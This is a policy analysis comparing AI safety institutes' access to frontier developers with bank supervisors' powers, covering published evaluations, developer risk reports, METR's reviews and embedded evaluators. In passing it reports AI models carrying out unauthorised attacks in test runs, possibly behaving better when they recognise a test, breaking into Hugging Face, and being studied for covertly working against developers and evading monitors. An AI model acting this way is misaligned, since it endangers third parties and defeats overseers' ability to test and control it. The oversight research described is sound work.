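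AISI's *Incident Report* describes the institute's role as evaluating models and "surfacing potential risks before they reach the public". That role doesn't include approving releases. Some people might prefer this, since AISI can report an alarming result without having to decide whether the risk justifies stopping a useful product. The drawback is that the company makes this judgement about its own product, often after planning the launch.

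### Published and unpublished evaluations

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. At least two of them, the joint reports with AISI on the upgraded Sonnet and o1, are public. CAISI has published other assessments too, but even if ten evaluations were public, more than 30 would not be. This comparison is rough because NIST doesn't explain what counts as one evaluation. The o1 report, for example, might count as one evaluation or as separate tests of cyber and biological ability.

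The public share is unlikely to have grown since. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out Trump's executive order, though CAISI continued to test models internally. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, adds that officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

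There was at least one exception. In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. Officials may have found this easier to release than bad news about an American company, but one case is not enough evidence of a policy.

AISI publishes more. By 25 November 2026, AISI's list of posts included eight whose titles or summaries report tests of models they name:

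| Published | Models tested |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| December 2024 | o1 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release Opus 4.5 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |

That makes 11 models in just over two years, and the Zero Energy results added GPT-6.2 Astra in December. The true number is probably higher, because some posts describe tests of several models without naming them in the summary. Other AISI findings appear only in developers' system cards. The list doesn't say how many tests AISI has completed, so readers can't calculate what share of them it has published.

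AISI also combines results into general trends. Its Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests, and the headline findings in DSIT's announcement cover AI systems as a group. For example, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Such findings are more useful to a minister deciding how much to spend on cyber defence than to a hospital choosing between two models, especially since the announcement acknowledges that protection varies between companies.

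### Private findings

Security is the most obvious reason to keep a finding private, because an attacker could use a detailed account of how to get around a safeguard until the developer fixes the problem. But this mostly justifies delaying publication. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw to the company, allow time for a repair and then publish. The disclosure of CAISI's findings about ChatGPT Agent roughly followed this practice. OpenAI repaired the flaws and described them publicly in September 2025. That month AISI also published work with the National Cyber Security Centre on how far this practice could apply to AI safeguards.

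Some faults can't be fixed quickly. If a method works on every model of a certain design, publishing it after one company has changed its filters could expose other companies' models. Classified tests are also difficult to publish because the questions may contain secret information about weapons. In both cases, an institute could still publish the model's name, the date and whether the developer had resolved the finding.

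The other argument for privacy is that a developer may more readily share an unfinished model or a list of known weaknesses if it doesn't expect them to be made public. This concern is reasonable because the institutes depend on developers' goodwill. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 weeks after AISI disclosed the unauthorised behaviour of Mythos 5, though no source has established that the disclosure was the reason. The White House's reported request to test models first is another possible explanation.

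However, the American restrictions on publication don't seem to have come from developers. The Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times attributes them to national security officials, while OpenAI was urging the government to strengthen CAISI. OpenAI's position suggests that developers could accept an institute that published some of its work, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted every finding published.

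Because the institutes' findings are secret, nobody outside can check whether a developer acted on them. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which fixes to describe in 2025, and a reader can't compare their accounts with a full list of what the institutes reported. Under the White House framework there may be no public account. CBS News reports that companies, like the government, don't have to release the results of a review or say that they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review of Astra "productive", which doesn't show how much, if anything, the reviewers found.

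Homeland Security News Wire argues that a published evaluation can also help companies that build products on a model tell whether a later failure came from the model or from how they set it up. They lose that help when the evaluation isn't published. If institutes publish only some evaluations, outsiders can't tell whether a model with no published evaluation passed, failed or was never tested.

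### What a clean result shows

A clean result means that testers did not find a particular problem in a particular version of a model under the conditions they used. Its strength depends partly on the number of runs. A model that carries out an unauthorised attack in 6.3% of runs, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in AISI's test, has about a one-in-seven chance of never attacking in 30 independent runs (0.937³⁰ ≈ 0.14). Hundreds of runs would make it very unlikely that testers miss the behaviour, but each run takes time and money.

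Running a test more times doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Astra had a clean result of 0% in OpenAI's comparison, but AISI's test then exposed a related failure. AISI found that information about earlier incidents helped it assess a model's behaviour. It added that testers also need to find failures that no previous model has shown, which it called an urgent and open technical question, according to Help Net Security. If a model recognises a simulation and attacks anyway, testers have learned something, but if it behaves well they may not know why.

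A clean result is even weaker evidence of how well the company manages risk. A model might be harmless only because it isn't very capable, despite its developer's careless procedures, while a developer with excellent procedures might produce a model that does badly with its safeguards off but control it well in practice. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about its internal process than a good test score, since it shows that staff could raise a problem and that leadership would give up a planned launch. It is still only one decision, and the public knows about it mainly from OpenAI.

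A bad result can also reveal more about a company than a clean one, if someone follows it up. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, which shows that a report from outside reached people who could act on it quickly. An institute could learn how well each company handles problems by recording every finding, the developer's response and the result of a second test.

AISI has begun to test some company controls directly, and in July 2026 it reported early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier developers use to watch their own models. This comes closer to examining a firm's risk management than testing a finished model does. OpenAI, for example, has a monitoring system that pages staff who can stop Astra's work. An institute can test from outside whether the system pages staff when it should, but it would need the company's records to find out how staff responded to earlier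 pages and whether anyone overruled them.

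## Access to internal risk assessments and governance records

AISI and CAISI can ask a developer for records of how its staff responded to an alarm, but unlike a bank supervisor, they cannot order the company to produce them. There is no public record of either institute reading a developer's full internal risk report, although Anthropic gave government testers unpublished "safeguards reports" in 2025. The best-documented outside reader is METR, a nonprofit evaluator. It has read unpublished versions of Anthropic's risk reports and questioned the company about them, on terms that let Anthropic veto METR's reviews.

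### What bank supervisors can demand

In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which have a federal charter. Under section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, an OCC examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The examination plainly covers risk assessments and board minutes, and the examiner doesn't need to know that a particular document exists before asking for it.

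The section is most explicit about refusals by a bank's affiliates, the other companies in its group. If an affiliate withholds information, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and could lose its charter rights. If a bank has not followed the OCC's recommendations within 120 days, the OCC may also publish its report on the bank after giving 90 days' notice. Publication is therefore a sanction in banking, which a bank can usually avoid by fixing the problem.

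Bank examinations also happen on a regular schedule, whether or not the bank has launched anything new, whereas the AI institutes' access mostly follows model releases. Section 1820(d) of the same title of the U.S. Code requires a federal agency to carry out a full on-site examination of each insured bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for well-run banks with assets below $3 billion.

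The main British statute is the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Section 165, *Regulators power to require information* (2021), lets the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) demand specified documents, or any documents of a specified description, by written notice with a reasonable deadline. An officer with written authorisation can demand them "without delay". The PRA must reasonably need the material for its work, a test that a bank's own account of its risks should easily meet. The PRA can also demand documents from other companies in the bank's group. Under section 177, a court can treat an unexcused refusal as contempt, and knowingly giving the PRA false information is a crime.

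If the PRA doubts what a bank has told it, it can use section 166 to get a report from a "skilled person", usually an accounting or consulting firm. The PRA can appoint the reviewer itself or make the bank hire one that the PRA has nominated or approved. The bank and its suppliers must give the reviewer all reasonable help, and a court can order them to do so. A similar power over AI developers would let a government commission the kind of review that METR now does by invitation, and the developer could not block it.

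Both powers depend on the supervisor knowing roughly what to ask about. Fundamental Rule 7 in the PRA's rulebook addresses this by requiring a bank to be open and cooperative and to disclose anything of which the PRA would reasonably expect notice. A bank that finds a serious error in the model it uses to price loans must therefore report it without waiting to be asked. The AI institutes have no equivalent power, and it is arguably the most important one they lack, because an outsider can hardly request a memo about a problem known only to the developer.

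The British power in Section 165A might even apply to an AI developer. It covers companies that supply services to banks, if the PRA considers that the service or its failure would be likely to pose a serious threat to the UK financial system. A developer whose model most British banks relied on could conceivably qualify. The PRA would normally have to warn the company and give reasons first. It could demand only documents relevant to financial stability, so it could not demand a report on biological weapons.

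### A UK bank's assessment of its own capital

The internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) in banking shows how a supervisor uses a document it receives. In the ICAAP, a bank works out how much capital it needs for the risks it runs. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

Staff in the finance and risk departments usually write the document, using figures from the lending and trading businesses. They describe the bank's plans, list its main risks and estimate the capital each one requires. The list includes risks that the standard formulas handle poorly, such as heavy lending to a single industry. They also estimate how the bank would fare in a severe recession and what it would do to recover, for example by cutting dividends.

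The board has to approve the result, so the directors can't later say that the risk department wrote it without their knowledge. In its supervisory statement on the process, SS31/15, the PRA expects the assessment to be part of how the bank is run and to inform its decisions. In practice, a committee of directors questions the assumptions before the full board signs. Most banks update the document at least once a year.

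PRA supervisors then compare the bank's estimates with the results of the PRA's own methods and with similar banks' estimates, question staff and directors about the weak points, and set a capital requirement on top of the standard minimum. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of risk-adjusted assets, so the standard minimum of 8% is £800 million. The bank argues in its ICAAP that it needs another £200 million, but the PRA decides on £300 million, so the bank must hold £1.1 billion.

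The PRA can also require a bank with bad governance to hold more capital. If it finds serious weaknesses in risk management, it can, under its published method, add a buffer of 10% to 40% of the part of the requirement that the bank must meet with its best-quality capital, mainly shareholders' money. For the bank in the example, that part is about £619 million, so the buffer would be between £62 million and £248 million. The bank would have to hold this extra capital even if it had never made a loss. In a bad case, the PRA could also commission a skilled person's report or restrict the bank's business.

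A developer's risk report has no such consequences. It usually rates the risk with a phrase such as "very low" rather than a number, so even an institute with a bank supervisor's powers would have no agreed way to turn a disagreement about the rating into a requirement.

### Committee papers, internal audits and board papers

A bank's internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP) document presents its final case for how much capital it needs, and supervisors use other records to check it. Risk committee minutes may show that someone objected to an assumption and was overruled. Internal auditors, who report to a committee of directors rather than to the managers they audit, record which controls failed and which fixes are overdue. Board papers show what the directors knew when they made a decision. A supervisor who reads all of these records can sometimes see that a warning became milder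 as it was passed to more senior people.

A developer produces similar records when it decides to release a model. For GPT-6 Astra, they would include the evidence given to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the group's recommendation, any dissent, and the leadership's reasons for accepting the recommendation. The public has only the company's account of the decision. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor of a frontier developer should see governance records. They also note that developers who share non-public information today usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

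Even a member of Congress has trouble getting such details without legal powers like those of bank examiners, who can question a bank's officers under oath. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about three security incidents involving its models. A follow-up letter from Casar's office (2026) lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

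### How supervisors keep bank papers confidential

Banks hand over damaging papers partly because the law restricts what the supervisor can do with them. American agencies treat examination reports and related papers as confidential supervisory information, and a bank generally can't publish even its own report without permission. The Freedom of Information Act has a separate exemption for bank examination records. Under its own rules, the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, can release exempt records only in limited circumstances. The rules also set out how litigants must serve a subpoena for them.

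Individual officials face penalties too. In the United States, a bank examiner who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans can be fined or imprisoned under *18 USC 1906*, with certain exceptions. The law does not ban all leaks, but agencies' own rules cover much of the rest. In Britain, section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act bars PRA staff from disclosing a firm's confidential information without consent or a legal exception, and breaking the rule is a crime.

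Documents also have to stay confidential when one agency passes them to another. U.S. Code, *Interagency data sharing*, provides for this for examination reports and other confidential supervisory information. Before sending information to a foreign supervisor, an American agency must, where necessary, get the supervisor's agreement to keep it confidential as far as the supervisor's own law allows, according to U.S. Code, *12 USC 3109*. CAISI and AISI would need a similar arrangement if one received a developer's risk report and wanted the other's opinion.

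People who sue banks often want the examination records as evidence. The bank examination privilege can keep these records out of court, because examiners and banks need a confidential and cooperative dialogue, as Scheffel, Epstein and Vlietstra (2016) explain in *The Basics of the Bank Examination Privilege*. Federal courts recognise the privilege but can override it for a good enough reason. State courts vary more, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn’t Work as Intended*. Delaware protects the records strictly, while Michigan's supreme court held in 1934 that a secrecy law didn't stop state officials from testifying about them. Banks therefore accept some risk that the contents of their records will be disclosed in court.

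The AI institutes have no comparable rules of their own. CAISI's staff are subject to the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authority, and public records law exempts such information. AISI can rely on similar exemptions in British law and on its contracts with developers. These protections are substantial, but they were not designed for officials who routinely read a company's most sensitive papers.

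### Legal privilege

A lawyer's advice to a client is normally privileged, meaning that the client's opponents in court can't see it. A client who shows the advice to an outsider usually loses that protection. According to the law firm K&L Gates, which cites a 2012 federal appeals court decision, most American courts hold that a client who shows the advice to a government agency gives up the privilege towards everyone.

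Under a statutory exception for banks, 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), a bank that gives privileged material to a federal banking agency during supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. Without the exception, a bank might have to choose between satisfying its regulator and protecting itself in court, as Lathrop GPM points out in *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified*.

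AI developers have no such exception when they deal with CAISI. In the closest precedent, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave privileged papers to a Department of Defense audit agency and argued that it had no choice because its defence contracts required the audits. A federal appeals court disagreed because MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. If handing over papers under a contractual obligation counts as a choice, handing them to CAISI under a voluntary agreement almost certainly does too.

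The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) faced the same problem when Congress created it after the 2008 financial crisis but did not include it in section 1828(x). The bureau wrote a rule, *Confidential Treatment of Privileged Information* (2012), which said that companies would not waive any privilege by giving it information during supervision. Congress added the bureau to the statute that December. CAISI could try to write a similar rule, but it would be in a weaker position because, unlike the CFPB, it can't compel companies to cooperate. CAISI would probably need an act of Congress.

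Section 1828(x) protects privileged papers that a bank has handed over to a supervisor, but lawyers disagree about whether the supervisor can demand them in the first place. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* tells banks that supervisors can fully interview in-house lawyers and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* takes the opposite view. British law is clearer because section 413 of the 2000 Act exempts privileged communications from the PRA's demands. English courts also accept that a company can show a privileged paper to one recipient in confidence without losing protection against others. That would help a developer sharing papers with AISI, though perhaps not if someone later sued the developer in an American court.

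Legal privilege explains less of the gap than this might suggest. Engineers and safety researchers write most of a risk report, and their technical findings don't become legal advice just because a lawyer has read them. Privilege is mainly a problem for release memos, which are likely to discuss the company's liability. A developer could remove the legal advice from a memo and share the rest.

### The developers' own risk reports

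Anthropic's Risk Reports are the nearest equivalent to a bank's internal capital adequacy assessment. They set out how the company's models might contribute to a catastrophe, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Anthropic began with a trial report on two of its 2025 models, which it described as practice for obligations its safety policy might later impose. It has since published reports in February and August 2026, and separate reports on particular models. The public versions may omit some passages.

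OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 provides for a Capabilities Report, on what a model can do, and a Safeguards Report, on whether the protections are good enough. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders have seen only a summary of the Safeguards Report for Astra.

Google DeepMind assesses its models under its Frontier Safety Framework and has published reports on some of them, including Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Under the framework's September 2025 revision, the company aims to share information with government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The company itself decides whether a model poses such a risk, so authorities would learn of the risks it identifies but could not check its judgement that a model poses none.

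| Document | Known readers of unpublished text | What AISI and CAISI are known to have |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic staff; METR, for some reports | The public text |
| OpenAI's Safeguards Report for Astra | Safety Advisory Group | The public summary |
| Google DeepMind's framework reports | None outside the company | The public text |
| Memos behind a release decision | Company staff and leadership | Nothing |

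The last column could understate what the institutes have. AISI talks to these companies constantly, and a developer that let METR read an unredacted report might well have let AISI do the same without announcing it. Anthropic's "safeguards reports" of 2025 are the clearest sign that the institutes sometimes receive such documents. Google DeepMind's promise to exchange more technical information with AISI might cover a risk report, but probably not board minutes.

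### What METR read and what it could not check

METR first reviewed one of these risk reports in 2025. It was Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that could help people misuse its models, as well as commercially sensitive text without enough public benefit. It asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

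METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, gives the clearest account of the arrangement. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. The team could question staff through a shared messaging channel and in comments on the document. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

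METR wrote that the five redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. Anthropic had withheld four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would do the company some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, and it wanted only some information from one passage made public.

The answers to METR's questions were more useful. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand, which reassured METR. Anthropic also disclosed problems with a test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the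 model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. One of the most important claims was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR was unsure about this because the model might behave better when it recognised a test. Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR withdrew two significant criticisms and six minor ones. A developer that wants its report to be accurate therefore also benefits from the process.

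METR's second review of 2026, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on whether a model could automate research and development, particularly AI research. Anthropic's older tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The report wrongly stated that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. Five had at first given a less reassuring answer, and Anthropic had followed up with each of them. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five never directly said the model fell short.

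Anthropic also showed METR the survey questions. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was that the model had less than a 50% chance of meeting the threshold within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was close to zero would have given the same answer. The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR thought this could have nudged them towards answers that ruled out the higher level.

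A reader with only the public report could have noticed the small sample but not the miscounted answer or the wording of the questions. METR (2026) judged the report's evidence inadequate and said that, based on it alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research.

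METR still had to take several points on trust. It received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, so it couldn't judge whether anyone had felt pressure to change an answer. A PRA supervisor in the same position could demand the messages themselves. METR didn't look closely at Anthropic's claim that AI research would show signs of automation earlier than other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in some of those fields. It also didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave other private information out of the report.

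The timing also limited what METR could influence. It published its first review of 2026 on 12 March and its second on 8 May, weeks and then months after Opus 4.6 went on sale. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from both reviews and veto their publication. Anthropic doesn't seem to have abused these powers. METR reworded one minor point about how Opus 4.6 had changed from the previous model, and the second review had no redactions. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

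Google, Meta and OpenAI have also opened up in this way, joining Anthropic in an early 2026 trial that examined the risk from AI agents inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. Statements like this are useful because they let the public know whether the missing material would have changed the result, while keeping that material confidential.

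Private review remains optional, however. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an external review of a Risk Report. It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, even though that report has a redacted incident. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) urged the trust to request one next time. Anthropic's policy now requires the company to disclose any redactions and lets it divide the unredacted text among several reviewers, according to a news item on Webull. Dividing the text limits what any one reviewer could leak, but it also makes contradictions between parts of the report harder for a reviewer to notice.

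### Whether the objections hold up

People may write less frankly if they expect an official to read their work. A researcher who thinks a test is worthless might use a milder word in writing, or make the point by phone instead. Bank supervision rules reduce this incentive by keeping papers out of the press and mostly out of court, and by making it risky to mislead a supervisor. These protections probably help without solving the problem, but their effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the warnings that bank staff never wrote down. Keeping documents internal doesn't guarantee candour either, since Anthropic's survey leaned towards a reassuring answer even though no supervisor was going to read it.

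Leaks are a more serious worry for AI than the banking comparison suggests. Bank supervisors already handle documents that could cause immediate damage, since a leaked ICAAP could start a run, but a central bank can respond by lending to the bank. Nobody can recall a leaked description of how to get past a filter on biological weapons. The sensible response is to control how people read the most dangerous passages. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see them, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although a reviewer would then have to trust the summary.

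The added risk of a leak also depends on who can already read these papers. Anthropic said that its technical employees generally, and METR, had access to the redacted text of its 2025 report. If that is still the practice, letting a few officials with security clearance read such text on Anthropic's own systems would add little risk. The argument is weaker for papers that only a few executives see.

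Trade secrets are a fair reason to withhold a passage from the public, as METR accepted for most of Anthropic's redactions, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an institute. Bank supervisors routinely read the plans of rival banks, and the law relies on those officials to keep the plans confidential. AI institutes differ in that they recruit from the companies whose secrets they would be reading, and lose staff to them. American law bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave their posts. A similar rule for AI would help address developers' fears about staff taking secrets to rivals, but it would also make it harder for the institutes to recruit.

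People who write a document mainly to satisfy an examiner may spend more effort on presentation than on the risk itself. Banks have this problem with the ICAAP, which can become a long annual document that few people in the business read. The PRA therefore asks whether managers use it, and supervisors can compare it with minutes and internal figures that staff produced for other purposes. An institute that received only a developer's polished risk report could not check the report this way. The internal review that Anthropic showed METR is more useful as a check, because the reviewers were trying to find fault with the report. Papers written before the release decision would be better still, because their writers did not yet know which conclusion the company would have to defend.

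## Access to risk staff and a standing presence inside the company

A bank supervisor who suspects a document is too polished can talk to the people who wrote it. Neither AISI nor CAISI has a published right to question an AI developer's staff. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices, which is the closest developers have come to the arrangement used in bank supervision. These evaluators come from nonprofits and private companies, not from either institute.

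### How bank supervisors use people

Supervisors of a large bank regularly meet its chief risk officer and its head of internal audit, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The risk officer assesses what the lenders and traders are doing, and the auditor checks whether everyone, including the risk officer's staff, follows the bank's rules. If the risk officer says a problem is under control but the auditor lists the fix as six months late, the supervisors know to examine that problem next.

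Bank supervisors can also ask to see junior staff without their managers. An analyst who thinks a model is unreliable may not want to say so in front of the person who approved it. In the UK, investigators appointed under the Financial Services and Markets Act can require people to attend an interview and answer questions. Supervisors rarely need that power for routine meetings, partly because banks know it exists.

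Conversations with risk staff can bring out doubts that nobody wrote down. If a report rates a risk as "very low", a supervisor can ask its author how sure they are and which test they would have run with another month. Conversations can also reveal that two people answer the same question differently, or that an executive can't explain the assumptions in a paper they signed. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, could not check Anthropic's employee survey in this way because it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

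Interviews are weaker evidence than documents in some respects, because people misremember events and managers can coach their staff. Supervisors therefore often use interviews to work out which records to request.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, requires a bank to name the person responsible for each of its most important functions, including risk and internal audit, so supervisors know whom to ask. Regulators must approve that person in advance. Senior managers have a personal duty to disclose anything of which the regulators would reasonably expect notice. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, which gives risk officers a personal reason to speak up. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer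 of TSB, £81,620 for failing to oversee a supplier properly before a disastrous computer migration.

US regulators assign examiners full-time to the largest banks. Thomas Curry, then head of the OCC, told the Senate in 2012 that about 65 of its examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase. Examiners who are there every week can learn about a new business while the bank is still planning it, but they can also miss a great deal. In 2012, traders in JPMorgan's London office lost more than $6 billion. Senate investigators later found that the bank had withheld information from the OCC and that the OCC had overlooked warning signs.

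Examiners who hear something worrying can require the bank to deal with it. In the US they usually start by telling the bank in writing what to fix. If the bank doesn't fix it, the agency can issue a cease-and-desist order, impose fines or remove managers. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until the bank had improved its governance and controls. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025.

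### The institutes' contact with developers' staff

The institutes talk to developers often, but mostly to engineers. Anthropic's 2025 account of its work with AISI and CAISI describes daily communication during critical phases and frequent technical discussions. OpenAI's engineers also heard from AISI during testing. Engineers can explain how a filter works but may not know why the company's leadership considered it good enough, and testers with only a few days left have little reason to ask.

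AISI's research memorandum with Google DeepMind provides for closer contact through joint projects. An AISI researcher who spends months studying chain-of-thought monitoring with Google DeepMind's staff will probably learn a fair amount about how the company uses it. But AISI would find it awkward to use that knowledge as a supervisor would, because the staff would soon stop talking freely if their remarks appeared in a report to ministers.

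Some institute staff used to work for AI developers. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became AISI's chief scientist, and Paul Christiano, who had run a research team at OpenAI, joined the US institute in 2024 as head of AI safety. Such people know how a developer makes decisions and whom to call, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and they may still owe their former employers confidentiality.

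None of the three published UK memoranda gives AISI a right to question anyone. NIST's summaries of the American agreements and President Trump's order of June 2026 don't mention one either. The unpublished agreements could contain such a right, but it would more likely cover the engineers who support a test than the risk staff, because the agreements are mainly about models. As far as the public record shows, the developer decides who joins each call.

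### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar risk work. It points out that outsiders already carry out on-site inspections in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

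METR had tried short versions of this before any company made a general promise. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

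In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in negotiations over the details, though Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

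On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted text.

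Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR interviewed key employees for its 2025 review, but an evaluator working in the building can also hear about problems that were never included in a risk report. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, but it is unclear whether Anthropic has formally agreed to them.

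The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Excluding privileged information makes sense while AI developers lack the statutory protection that banks have for it. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it generally tries to share details when the stakes justify it, after an internal check.

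Anthropic itself made the comparison with bank examiners and conceded that it was imperfect. METR's first major report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows one difference. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

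Bank examinations are even more secret, but the agency that can act on them reads the full report. No government official is known to have read METR's redacted evidence.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. For example, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models covertly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice if they did, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

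| Developer | Evaluator | Subject | Main limit on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged papers or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | More limited access and publication rights than METR |
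| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models subvert safeguards | Can interview only employees OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals during training | Serves mainly OpenAI's own researchers |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |

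OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If another employee approaches them, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says nobody from the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing.

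Evaluators may also be unable to publish what they learn in interviews. Under the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from an employee discussion unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if the monitoring records show the gap, but otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of reports, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish anything that only employees remember. A bank supervisor, by contrast, doesn't need the bank's confirmation to write a finding.

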